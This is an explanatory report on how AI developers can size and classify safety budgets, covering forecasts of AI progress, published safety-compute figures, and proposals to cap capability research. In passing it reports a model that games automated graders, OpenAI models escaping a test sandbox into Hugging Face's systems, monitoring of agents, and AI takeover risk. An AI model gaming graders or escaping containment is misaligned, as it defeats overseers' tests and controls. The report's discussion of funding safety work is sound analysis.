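# How AI developers should set safety budgets when research progress is hard to forecast

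## What a safety budget covers and why research progress is hard to forecast

A safety budget is the compute, staff and calendar time that an AI developer sets aside for making its systems safer. The developers with the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do this work alongside capability research, which aims to make models more powerful. Both need the same chips and many of the same skills, so a company has to decide how to divide its resources between them, usually months before anyone knows what the safety work will produce.

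Compute is time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The safety share is safety compute divided by a total, which needs to be stated because the share depends on it. A developer that spends 5 units of compute on safety, 50 on all its research and 200 on everything, including serving customers, has a safety share of 10% of research compute and 2.5% of all compute. Staff means the researchers, engineers and testers who do the work. Calendar time, which is easier to overlook, is mostly the time between finishing a model and releasing it. More chips and people can only partly make up for a lack of it, such as when a tester gets the model four days before launch.

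These resources go to three main kinds of work. Safety research looks for methods that do not exist yet, such as a dependable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users. Testing before release checks what a particular model can and will do, for instance whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Safeguards in production are the filters and monitors that run while customers use the model. Research mainly requires people and experimental compute. Testing takes time just when the company most wants to launch. A safeguard uses a little compute on every request for as long as the company sells the model.

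### One figure, three purposes

Managers use a budget to forecast what an activity will cost, to allocate resources to it, and to set a target for later judging the people in charge. One figure can serve all three purposes only when costs are certain.

Suppose a team wants to develop a test for hidden goals in a model, and thinks the project is equally likely to take 60 or 180 units of compute. The average is 120. If leadership wants to be sure that the team can finish, it has to allocate 180. But 180 is too loose as a target, because a team allowed to use that much has little reason to stop at 60. If leadership uses 120 as the forecast, the allocation and the target, the forecast will be off by 60 either way, the allocation will run out half the time, and the target will be either trivial or impossible to meet. These problems get worse as the gap between the two possible outcomes widens.

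The team also has a reason to pad its forecast if it knows leadership will hold it to that number. Updating the forecast every few months (a rolling forecast) keeps it current, but a target that changes with every update is not very useful for judging performance.

### What a developer can and cannot know in advance

Some parts of the budget are easy to predict. A company can calculate next year's payroll from headcount and salaries, and it knows how many chips it has contracted for and roughly when they will arrive. In 2023, OpenAI pledged its Superalignment team a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, an amount it could have calculated that day.

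Other budget lines carry ordinary risk, meaning that people know the possible outcomes and can agree on their probabilities. For example, some chips in a large computing cluster fail every week. Nobody knows which ones will fail, but the operator can use failure records to work out how many spares to keep.

Research findings are harder to forecast. Planners call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, the possible outcomes or their probabilities. Five researchers may well give five different dates for when a dependable test for deception will exist, or one may object to the question. A manager can assign a probability to each answer, but has no similar past cases to check it against, and so no good way to calculate a margin.

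The work that a new model will demand is also hard to forecast. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. It describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but often mistakes what the user wanted, and that is good at producing whatever an automated grader will mark highly. Mowshowitz had thought that models no longer misread users in this way. This is one reviewer's judgement, backed by mostly negative user reactions. If it is right, a safety team that had wound down its work on such misreadings would have had to restart it with no money budgeted for it.

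### How well people have forecast AI progress

Much of the safety work a model needs depends on its capabilities, since a model that can break into computer networks needs tests and safeguards that a weaker one does not. Capabilities can improve quickly, as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which an AI agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the benchmark in its March 2026 paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard test setup and 99.9% on an adapted one that preserves its reasoning from one request to the next. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quoted, and 100% on the adapted one,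 as Faisal reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

Part of that climb comes from how people ran the test. In July, OpenAI's engineers had already tripled an earlier model's score by switching on two settings, without changing the model (OpenAI, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Anyone forecasting in the spring would have had to guess both what the next models could do and which test setup's scores would count.

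To show that nobody expected a steep rise, one needs forecasts written down beforehand and scored afterwards. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who predicted the values of a set of measures at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
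| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts were respectable on most of the benchmarks, so AI progress can be forecast to some extent, but some of the misses were in areas that matter for safety. Cybench, the benchmark furthest above its forecast, is the one closest to a dangerous ability. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. The figure for persuasion was 40%, but that question was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category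 from its framework in April. This is a small example of deep uncertainty, because what happened was not among the outcomes people had assigned probabilities to.

If usage grows roughly in step with revenue, a team that had provided monitoring compute for the forecast $16 billion of revenue would have needed nearly twice as much. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, but Epoch AI calculated that even from the correct baseline, growth at the upper end of what many respondents seemed to assume would have given only $19.2 billion. The respondents were recruited largely through a newsletter and posts on X, and most expected very rapid progress, so if anything one would have expected them to guess high.

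Other forecasting exercises, older and newer, have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) about AI, among other subjects. Both groups underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, the superforecasters more so, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), one forecaster's review of ten predictions made that January, found that by August milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead and video and logistics about on schedule. But the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that one measure of coding ability was advancing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with *AI 2027*, the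 project's scenario of very fast progress. The project then found an error in that curve, and the pace was 1.04 times that of a corrected one. So a planner cannot simply take the experts' forecast and adjust it slightly upward.

Experts also disagree in their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compared predictions for a hard programming benchmark. The median forecasts for 2030 were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected models to solve at least 60% of the benchmark. A year of results may not settle such disagreements. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later.

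### When a finding undercuts the plan

These forecasts all concern capabilities, revenue and risk ratings. For safety research, the evidence here is a single case rather than a forecasting score. The case comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

Researchers largely gave up on studying networks one neuron at a time because single neurons, units whose activity rises and falls with the input, seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The best-known example, in an image model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying anything, and much of the field went on to train a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to do this. That takes compute and people,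 and whether it is worth funding depends heavily on whether neurons do mix unrelated concepts.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. Cammarata had helped to find the original example of superposition in 2019 and now considers that example a mistake. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of cases in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons on its most generous measure. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. They found a neuron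 contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports the claim that only a small part of a network's neurons matters at any moment, but *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) objected that its figures for this came from one model. Across 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. The biggest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, which leaves far more neurons to interpret, however clean each one is. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone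 and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons steered a model about as well as trained methods did and helped auditors find hidden behaviour, but they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Someone who fixed a year's interpretability budget in January 2026 on the assumption that neurons are unreadable would have good reason to reconsider by December, but no clear guidance on what to do instead. Part of the change came from outside safety spending. Cammarata credits changes in network design that engineers had made to help deep networks learn, and that happened to make the neurons easier to read. One episode cannot show how often such reversals happen, but it does show that a budget can go wrong even when nobody overspends or misses a deadline.

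### An older record, from weapons development

One of the early systematic studies of how far research and development plans drift is Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). It compared the first and latest production-cost estimates for 22 American weapon systems. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the quantity ordered. The latest estimate averaged 2.4 times the first under one analyst's adjustments and 3.2 times under the other's. Delivery dates, available for ten of the systems, slipped by two years on average and by five in the worst case.

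The errors were larger for more ambitious systems. In the analysts' two sets of figures, systems that sought a small technical advance ended at 1.3 and 1.4 times the first estimate, and those that sought a large one ended at 5.0 and 3.4 times. Multiplying ambitious estimates by five would correct the average error in the first set but not the variation between systems, since the ten ambitious systems in that set ranged from 1.0 to 14.7 times the first estimate. Four of them came in close to the first estimate (three of these estimates were made fairly late in the programme), so the multiplier would have overfunded them almost fivefold. It would also have given the worst case only about a third of what it needed.

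Marshall and Meckling also explain why the estimates went wrong, and their explanation applies to other fields better than their ratios do. Estimators calculated the cost of a particular design and development plan, buyers treated the result as the price of a level of performance, and then the design changed. A safety team is in much the same position. It can say fairly exactly what eight researchers and a block of chips cost for a year, but leadership wants to know the price of a reliable test for deception, which can't be read off that figure. Calling such a test "feasible" doesn't help either, unless somebody attaches a cost and a date.

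The ratios need careful interpretation because they come from military contractors who had strong reasons to bid low and faced little penalty for it afterwards. They also measure the cost of building equipment from ideas that engineers had already tested. Marshall and Meckling left out basic research to keep the subject manageable, and said they did not think it was any less uncertain. Much safety research is closer to basic research than to building equipment from tested ideas.

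Better forecasting would help with some of this, and a developer should use it where past data exist. For the rest, it makes sense to judge a budgeting process by its results when forecasts fail. A hoped-for method might arrive two years late, the next model might need twice the expected testing, or a finding in October might remove the reason for a project funded in January. Under a good process, the developer still finishes the necessary tests before release, keeps the safeguards running, and can move people and chips from projects that are no longer useful to ones that are.

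## Deciding what counts as safety spending, and what developers spend now

A developer needs to decide what counts as safety spending before it decides how much to spend. Otherwise the people who have to meet the spending target will also decide what counts toward it, and they can usually meet it faster by relabelling old work than by starting new work.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of compute and uses 450 to serve customers, 50 to run safeguards and 500 for research, including 30 for safety research. Its safety share is 6% of research compute (30 of 500), 3% of all compute (30 of 1,000), or 8% of all compute if safeguards count (80 of 1,000). A promise from leadership of "10% for safety" would require 20 more units if it meant research compute, and 70 more if it meant all compute and safeguards don't count.

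The measures also drift apart as the company grows. Suppose customer use doubles, the safeguards double with it, and research stays the same.

| Safety share | Before | After customer use doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research as a share of research compute | 6% | 6% |
| Safety research as a share of all compute | 3% | 2% |
| Safety research and safeguards as a share of all compute | 8% | 8.7% |

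The company's safety share has stayed the same, fallen by a third or risen, depending on the measure, even though its safety researchers have the same chips as before.

Relabelling can change the safety share of research compute more than growth can. Suppose 45 of the 470 units of capability research go to training the model to follow instructions better, which arguably makes it safer too. If the company counts those 45 units as safety research, that share rises from 6% to 15% with no change in how the company uses its compute.

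### The hard cases

Work that makes a model both safer and more useful is probably the hardest to classify. Fixing the misreadings that Mowshowitz described in GPT-6.2 Astra would prevent some harmful mistakes and also improve the product. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of how a developer should divide its chips, Gan (2026) notes that outsiders can detect and count compute but have more trouble telling safety research from capability research, partly because legitimate safety research can advance capability.

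Ordinary engineering can also help safety, as with the design changes that Cammarata credited with making neurons easier to read. If a developer counted everything that turned out to help safety, much of its ordinary engineering would qualify. It would be better to count only work that the company would not have paid for without a safety benefit, though the people who know whether it would have are often the ones who want the work to count.

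Safeguard classifiers, the models that check customers' conversations for misuse, look easier to count, because a classifier that runs as a separate program has its own compute bill. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) lists such classifiers separately from both research and serving customers, which makes sense because the cost of safeguards rises and falls with sales.

But sometimes the model that serves the customer also does the checking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation, and the model reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This costs little because the chips still hold the conversation in processed form,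 so the model only has to read one instruction and write a few words. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Anthropic uses self-assessment alongside its other classifiers. But if the developer in the example found a way to do its 50 units of checking equally well with 10, and used the other 40 to serve customers, its safety share including safeguards would fall from 8% to 4%. Customers would be no less protected. Zhang and colleagues also expect the assessments to improve as the models do, so capability research would also improve this safeguard. A spending figure for safeguards therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of how well they work.

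Monitoring the developer's own AI agents raises a different problem, because the spending is hard to classify. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code. OpenAI has since begun running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. There is good reason to call this safety spending, since the system exists to catch dangerous behaviour. But it is also a running cost of capability research, because without the risky work there would be nothing to monitor.

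Suppose the developer in the example uses 20 units of compute, taken from other capability work, to monitor 100 units of risky research. If it counts those 20 units as safety research, its safety share of research compute rises from 6% to 10%, although nobody has studied a new safety question. The share would also keep rising as the company did more risky work. Monitoring should therefore be listed separately, preferably next to the work it covers. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose would allow this, because each monitoring entry would identify the jobs being monitored.

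Security belongs partly in the safety budget. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can remove its safeguards. The weights are also among the company's most valuable property, so it would guard them anyway. Only protection beyond what a purely commercial company would provide counts as safety spending, and there is no agreed baseline for that. Anthropic's safety roadmap includes "moonshot" research into ideas such as isolated networks, though the company doubts that they are feasible in the next year or two. Much of the cost would be staff time and slower work for everyone on the network, and a safety share based on compute leaves both out.

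Evaluations are hard to classify because the same test can serve two teams. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as one that measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than a specific capability. An example would be asking a model about the right dose of a drug and checking whether it handles the question properly. By that definition, testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon is not a safety evaluation, even though safety is the main reason to run the test. Other capability tests, such as those for programming, mostly help researchers track a new model's progress.

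Dean and Larsen treat evaluations as internal use of models, and they divide internal use by whether it significantly helps capability. A simpler rule for a company might be to count a test as safety spending if a bad result can delay or change a release, and as capability research if the research team would have run it anyway to measure progress. Some tests will meet both conditions, so the company needs a default category for them.

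### When in doubt, count it as capability research

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes such a default. Westover and Sheffield published the classification in November as part of an effort to slow AI progress through legislation or voluntary commitments that limit the compute companies use to improve capabilities. Such limits need a standard definition of what they cover.

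They set several requirements for the definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or relabel their work to escape the definition. The definition should also be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all of these requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower definition because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to make models safer, and because access for outside customers spreads both power and information about what the models can do. So they exclude certain kinds of work, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If those exclusions prove too hard to enforce, they would drop one or both, and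 that work would again be subject to the limit.

They accept that no definition will capture exactly what improves capability. In doubtful cases, they would much rather count harmless work as capability research than leave out real capability research. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. Dean and Larsen similarly count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety.

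The effect on a developer depends on whether it faces a cap on capability research or a minimum for safety. Under a cap, every unit of compute it can relabel as safety research frees a unit for capability research. Suppose the developer with 1,000 units may spend 15% of them, or 150 units, on capability, which is the cap Larsen and Dean use in a shorter post on their proposal. If it could count the 45 units of instruction training as safety research, it would in practice have 195 units for capability. The strict default removes most of that gain, because the developer would have to show that the training did nothing for capability.

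Under the same default, those 45 units of mixed work use up 30% of the company's allowance, so it has a reason to replace them with capability research that has a larger payoff, or to look for safety methods with no commercial use. A strict boundary could discourage some of the most valuable safety work, since product teams will want to adopt a safety method that also makes a model more useful.

If a developer has set a minimum for safety spending, undercounting under the strict default means it must fund more work that is clearly for safety to reach that minimum. Overcounting lets it reach the minimum with work that was going ahead anyway. For a company that sets its own safety budget, undercounting seems the less harmful error. To soften the effect on mixed work, the company can list that work on a separate line, outside the safety share, so that leadership can see and protect it without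 counting it towards the minimum.

The scheme ignores work that uses little compute, which is reasonable when the aim is to limit compute. But a safety budget that did the same would leave out, for example, a team of eight people who study how models fail and rarely run anything large. The budget has to record their salaries and time separately.

Not all compute outside capability research goes to safety research. In an illustrative breakdown, Dean and Larsen give 64% of a company's compute to capability research, 4% to research with minimal benefit for capability, 4% to safeguard classifiers and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% is customer use that feeds back into training, and 7% is idle. Research with minimal benefit for capability may also do nothing for safety, so a developer would still have to show what that 4% is for.

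### What developers have published

Anthropic has published the most direct figure. It estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%. The two categories may overlap because AI agents can also do safety research.

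Anthropic released the estimate in September, along with measures of how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee its agents. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company had set out its methods so that other developers could use them, and quoted its view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic also said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to have outside evaluators monitor such figures. Others, including Lifland (2026) in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, want regular audited reports from every leading developer.

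The main limitation of the 6% figure is that it covers just over a week. A large training run during that period would have lowered the share, and a round of safety tests before a release would have raised it, even if the year's budget stayed the same. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". There is no separate set of safety chips to count, so the estimate depends on how the company labelled its jobs, and classifying the hard cases above differently could easily change it by a few percentage points.

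The 6% figure is also a share of research compute, so it has to be converted before comparing it with a share of all compute. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If research took between half and three-quarters of the total, the 6% comes to 3–4.5% of all compute, or very roughly $270–400 million for the half-year. This assumes that the July week was typical and that a dollar buys about as much compute for research as for other uses.

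The amount spent on safety is growing quickly even if the share is not. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. If 3–4.5% of that went to safety, the company spent about as much on safety compute in three months as it had spent on all its compute in 2023. Both the 6% figure and the dollar amounts are needed to see that safety spending has grown quickly while other spending has grown by many more dollars.

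Other percentages in circulation are assumptions and don't show what any company spends. Gan's scenario assumes a developer that puts 5% of all its compute into safety research, and the 4% in Dean and Larsen's breakdown is also an example.

OpenAI has disclosed the compute cost of one safety system but, as far as is publicly known, not the share of its resources that currently goes to safety. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a company blog post of 18 August about the monitoring that followed the Hugging Face breach. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the addition. If that work uses a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring adds 2% to the company's total, and if it uses half, monitoring adds 10%. The 20% figure is separate from OpenAI's 2023 pledge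 of a fifth of its compute, and whether OpenAI kept that pledge is disputed.

The same post described delays that would not show up in safety's share of compute. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while staff strengthened the company's research systems and attacked them to find weaknesses. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Measured in calendar time, this may have been one of the year's larger commitments to safety, but the company could have used the chips for other work in the meantime.

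The nearest thing to a public figure for Google DeepMind's safety spending is a count of its publications. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which then went back only to 2023. Finke used a language model to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, rounded each estimate to yes or no, and fitted a trend for each company. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

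That ranking goes against the companies' reputations, and there are good reasons not to read it as a ranking of budgets. Readers of the version Finke posted for discussion pointed out that it had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where much of the company's safety work appears, and Finke agreed that a second version should include it. Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share, and that none of the companies publishes most of its work on making those models more capable. The count also gives a short post the same weight as a year's project. Finke had already called this the analysis's biggest fault, and suggested that the fall at Anthropic might only mean that its product teams had started publishing more.

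Current figures for safety staff are harder still to find. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI and a database that includes staff numbers for many AI companies, but its overview gives no safety share for either. Sorting the postings into safety and other roles would show whom the companies hoped to hire, which can differ a good deal from who works there. Some roles would also be hard to classify, for the same reasons that some uses of compute are.

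Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu do not appear to have published any figures for safety compute or safety staff. A developer that wants to compare its safety share with a competitor's therefore has about a week of data from one company, and the comparison is meaningful only if the developer counts the same work as safety as that company does.

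## Choosing the size of the safety share, its timing and who gives up the compute

After settling what counts as safety spending, a developer has to decide how much to spend. It can reserve a fixed share of its compute, add up the resources needed for the projects it wants to run, or estimate how much risk each further unit of compute would remove and stop when the next unit would remove too little to justify using it.

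### Three ways to set the total

A fixed share requires the least information, since leadership only needs to know its total compute and what counts as safety work. But the amount of useful safety work may not grow at the same rate as compute. Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure quadrupled in a year, from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion, according to the company filing that Gan cites. A safety team with a fixed share would have roughly four times the compute a year later, whether or not it had four times as many experiments worth running. If compute stayed flat in a year when a new model needed twice the usual testing, the team would have too little.

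When compute grows this fast, it matters a lot whether a developer pledges a share of its compute or a fixed amount. OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fixed amount, to be used over four years. If a company pledged a fifth of its current compute and its total then quadrupled in a year, the pledged chips would be only a twentieth of the new total.

Adding up what each project needs works well for routine work. A developer can calculate its monitoring needs from an overhead like the 20% that Constantin reported for OpenAI, and it can estimate its standard pre-release tests in much the same way. Research is harder because the developer must either guess what a method nobody has invented will need or leave it out. If the guesses resemble the early weapons estimates that Marshall and Meckling studied, they will be too low. The total also leaves out any work that next year's surprises will require.

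To use the third method, leadership needs to know how much each addition of compute reduces risk. Suppose 10 more units would lower the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4.8%, and the next 10 only from 4.8% to 4.75%. Leadership could then compare each reduction with the revenue or discoveries the same compute would produce elsewhere. This would be the best method if anyone had such figures, but estimates of the starting risk alone vary widely. The ones Gan collects include 75% for a rush to very capable AI with almost no safety effort, 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, and medians of 5–10% in surveys. These estimates describe different events, and a company would still have to choose one.

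*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, describes a direct limit on risk as the ideal, such as 1% a month as judged by outside assessors. But the AI Futures Project expects such a limit to be hard to run well, because companies will press the assessors to call their models safe and nobody can prove a biased judgement wrong.

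A company can use different methods for different parts of its budget. It can estimate what its monitoring, testing and safeguards will need, and set a share for research. It can then use a risk model to see which assumptions would justify a larger or smaller share, even if nobody trusts the model's exact output.

### The numbers people have proposed

Six AI and chip companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. The accord does not set any amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out, and the numbers in circulation are recommendations.

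*Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, proposed the highest share, at least a third of AI research and development budgets for safety and ethical use. If research takes between half and three-quarters of a company's compute, a third of that is 17–25% of all its compute. However, the proposal covers whole budgets, including salaries, and "ethical use" includes work that many companies would not put in a safety budget. Because the fraction is so round, it seems more likely to be a statement of priorities than the result of a calculation.

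In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, makes a more specific proposal. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear power, taking the midpoint of cited estimates that safety makes up at least 20–30% of a plant's capital costs.

The score of 205 seems to come from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the 2026 Binance hack, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3–6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, a model at 205 is 7.2 doublings higher, or about 147 times as dangerous. Multiplying the hack's damage by 147 gives roughly $440–880 billion, a range that includes the Chernobyl figure.

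ptd admits that the doubling rate is a gross simplification, and the answer depends on it heavily. If danger doubled every 10 points, the same sum would put the threshold at 241. The nuclear comparison is weak for another reason. Engineers know how reactors fail and can buy containment buildings and backup pumps at a known price, whereas a developer would be spending much of its 25% to find out what to build. ptd's better argument is political. The post calls 25% obviously not enough so close to AI that outperforms top experts, which one forecast puts at 210 points, but sees it as something companies might accept and later build on.

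The AI Futures Project also uses 25% as an example of a legal minimum for safety, alongside a 70% minimum for serving customers, which leaves at most 5% for capability research. Its proposal would start with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research instead. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so that any capability advance would also help their competitors. The government would raise the minimum only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress.

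Other proposals limit capability research directly. Dean and Larsen of the AI Futures Project roughly estimate that capping it at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI very rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

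A cap on capability research does not guarantee more compute for safety research. In Dean and Larsen's example of a cap of about 20%, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%. Of the 45 percentage points this frees, 32 go to customers, about 7 to safeguard classifiers and about 7 to research that does little for capability. A company could also give customers all the freed compute. Under a 15% cap, the developer with 1,000 units in the earlier example would have to free 320 of the 470 units it uses for capability research. If all 320 went to customers, its safety share of research compute would rise from 6% to almost 17%, but the safety team would gain only time and no extra compute.

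| Source | Figure | Share of all compute for safety research | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's estimate for a week in July 2026 | 6% of research compute | 3–4.5% | Job labels |
| Bengio and colleagues | At least a third of research budgets | 17–25% | Judgement |
| ptd | 25% of compute by 205 ECI points | 25% | Nuclear plant costs |
| AI Futures Project | Minimum rising from 5% to 25% | 5–25% | Worked example |
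| Dean and Larsen | Cap of 15–20% on capability research | 11% at most in their example | Estimated delay |

Most proposed safety shares are several times what the one company with a published figure appears to spend. The agreement among these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks, because none of the proposals is based on measuring what more safety compute achieves.

Some proposals replace the fixed number with a schedule or a condition. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on research compute for risks that could appear suddenly and a progressive tax below the cap for harms that grow more smoothly. IFP, an American think tank, would have companies move resources out of risky kinds of automated AI research only once that research passed a set threshold. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland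 and romeo (2026) compare caps with lags, which would let companies use only models several months old for AI research. They judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, since a cap slows research immediately and a lag slows it more in the long run.

### The case for a smaller share

Extra safety compute may not help very much. Gan assumes that half of what a company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn it from models already in use. The other half is assumed to grow with the square root of the safety share. The speed of learning, relative to the speed at a 5% share, is then ½ + ½ × √(share ÷ 5%).

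| Safety share of all compute | Speed of learning |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 1.21 |
| 15% | 1.37 |
| 25% | 1.62 |
| 30% | 1.72 |

Under this assumption, five times the compute makes learning only 62% faster. But raising the share from 5% to 10% adds about twice as much speed as raising it from 25% to 30%, so the table is a better reason to avoid a very large share than to choose a very small one.

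A company may also run out of good safety projects. A team of 30 researchers can design only so many experiments, and if it must use more compute than those experiments need, some will go to work that mostly helps capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work anyway. A small budget can itself cause a lack of projects, though, since people rarely plan experiments they have no hope of running. A company that has more compute than ideas can also give some of the compute away, and the AI Futures Project would count donations to outside safety nonprofits towards the minimum.

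How far a company would fall behind its competitors depends on how much compute affects the pace of research. Gan assumes that the pace grows with the square root of research compute. By that formula, a company that cut capability research from 50% to 40% of its compute and gave the difference to safety would finish an 18-month stretch of progress about 1.3 months late. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a similar exponent, 0.45, and attributes the rest to research labour, human or automated. With that exponent, the delay would be about 1.2 months.

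Losing about a month matters much less when a rival is half a year behind than when it is three weeks behind. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at 4–8 months and thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from American models and methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States' real advantage is having about nine times China's compute, so it may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. That argument assumes all American companies slow down together, so it doesn't apply to an individual developer deciding whether to slow down while its American competitors carry on.

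Taking compute from capability research slows progress, and IFP stresses that slower progress delays benefits such as new medicines and economic growth. A company can also take the compute from customers, who then lose something immediately.

### Gan's model, step by step

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, puts these costs into one model, where a regulator decides how a single developer divides its compute. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate coding to when it outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At "full speed", the developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers, and the period lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share is a growing amount of compute.

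At every moment there is some danger of losing control of the AI for good. Part of it builds up with each month that a model of a given strength is in use, and part comes with each gain in strength, however long the gain takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that scales down all later danger:

danger per month = (danger from time + danger from progress) × e^(−S)

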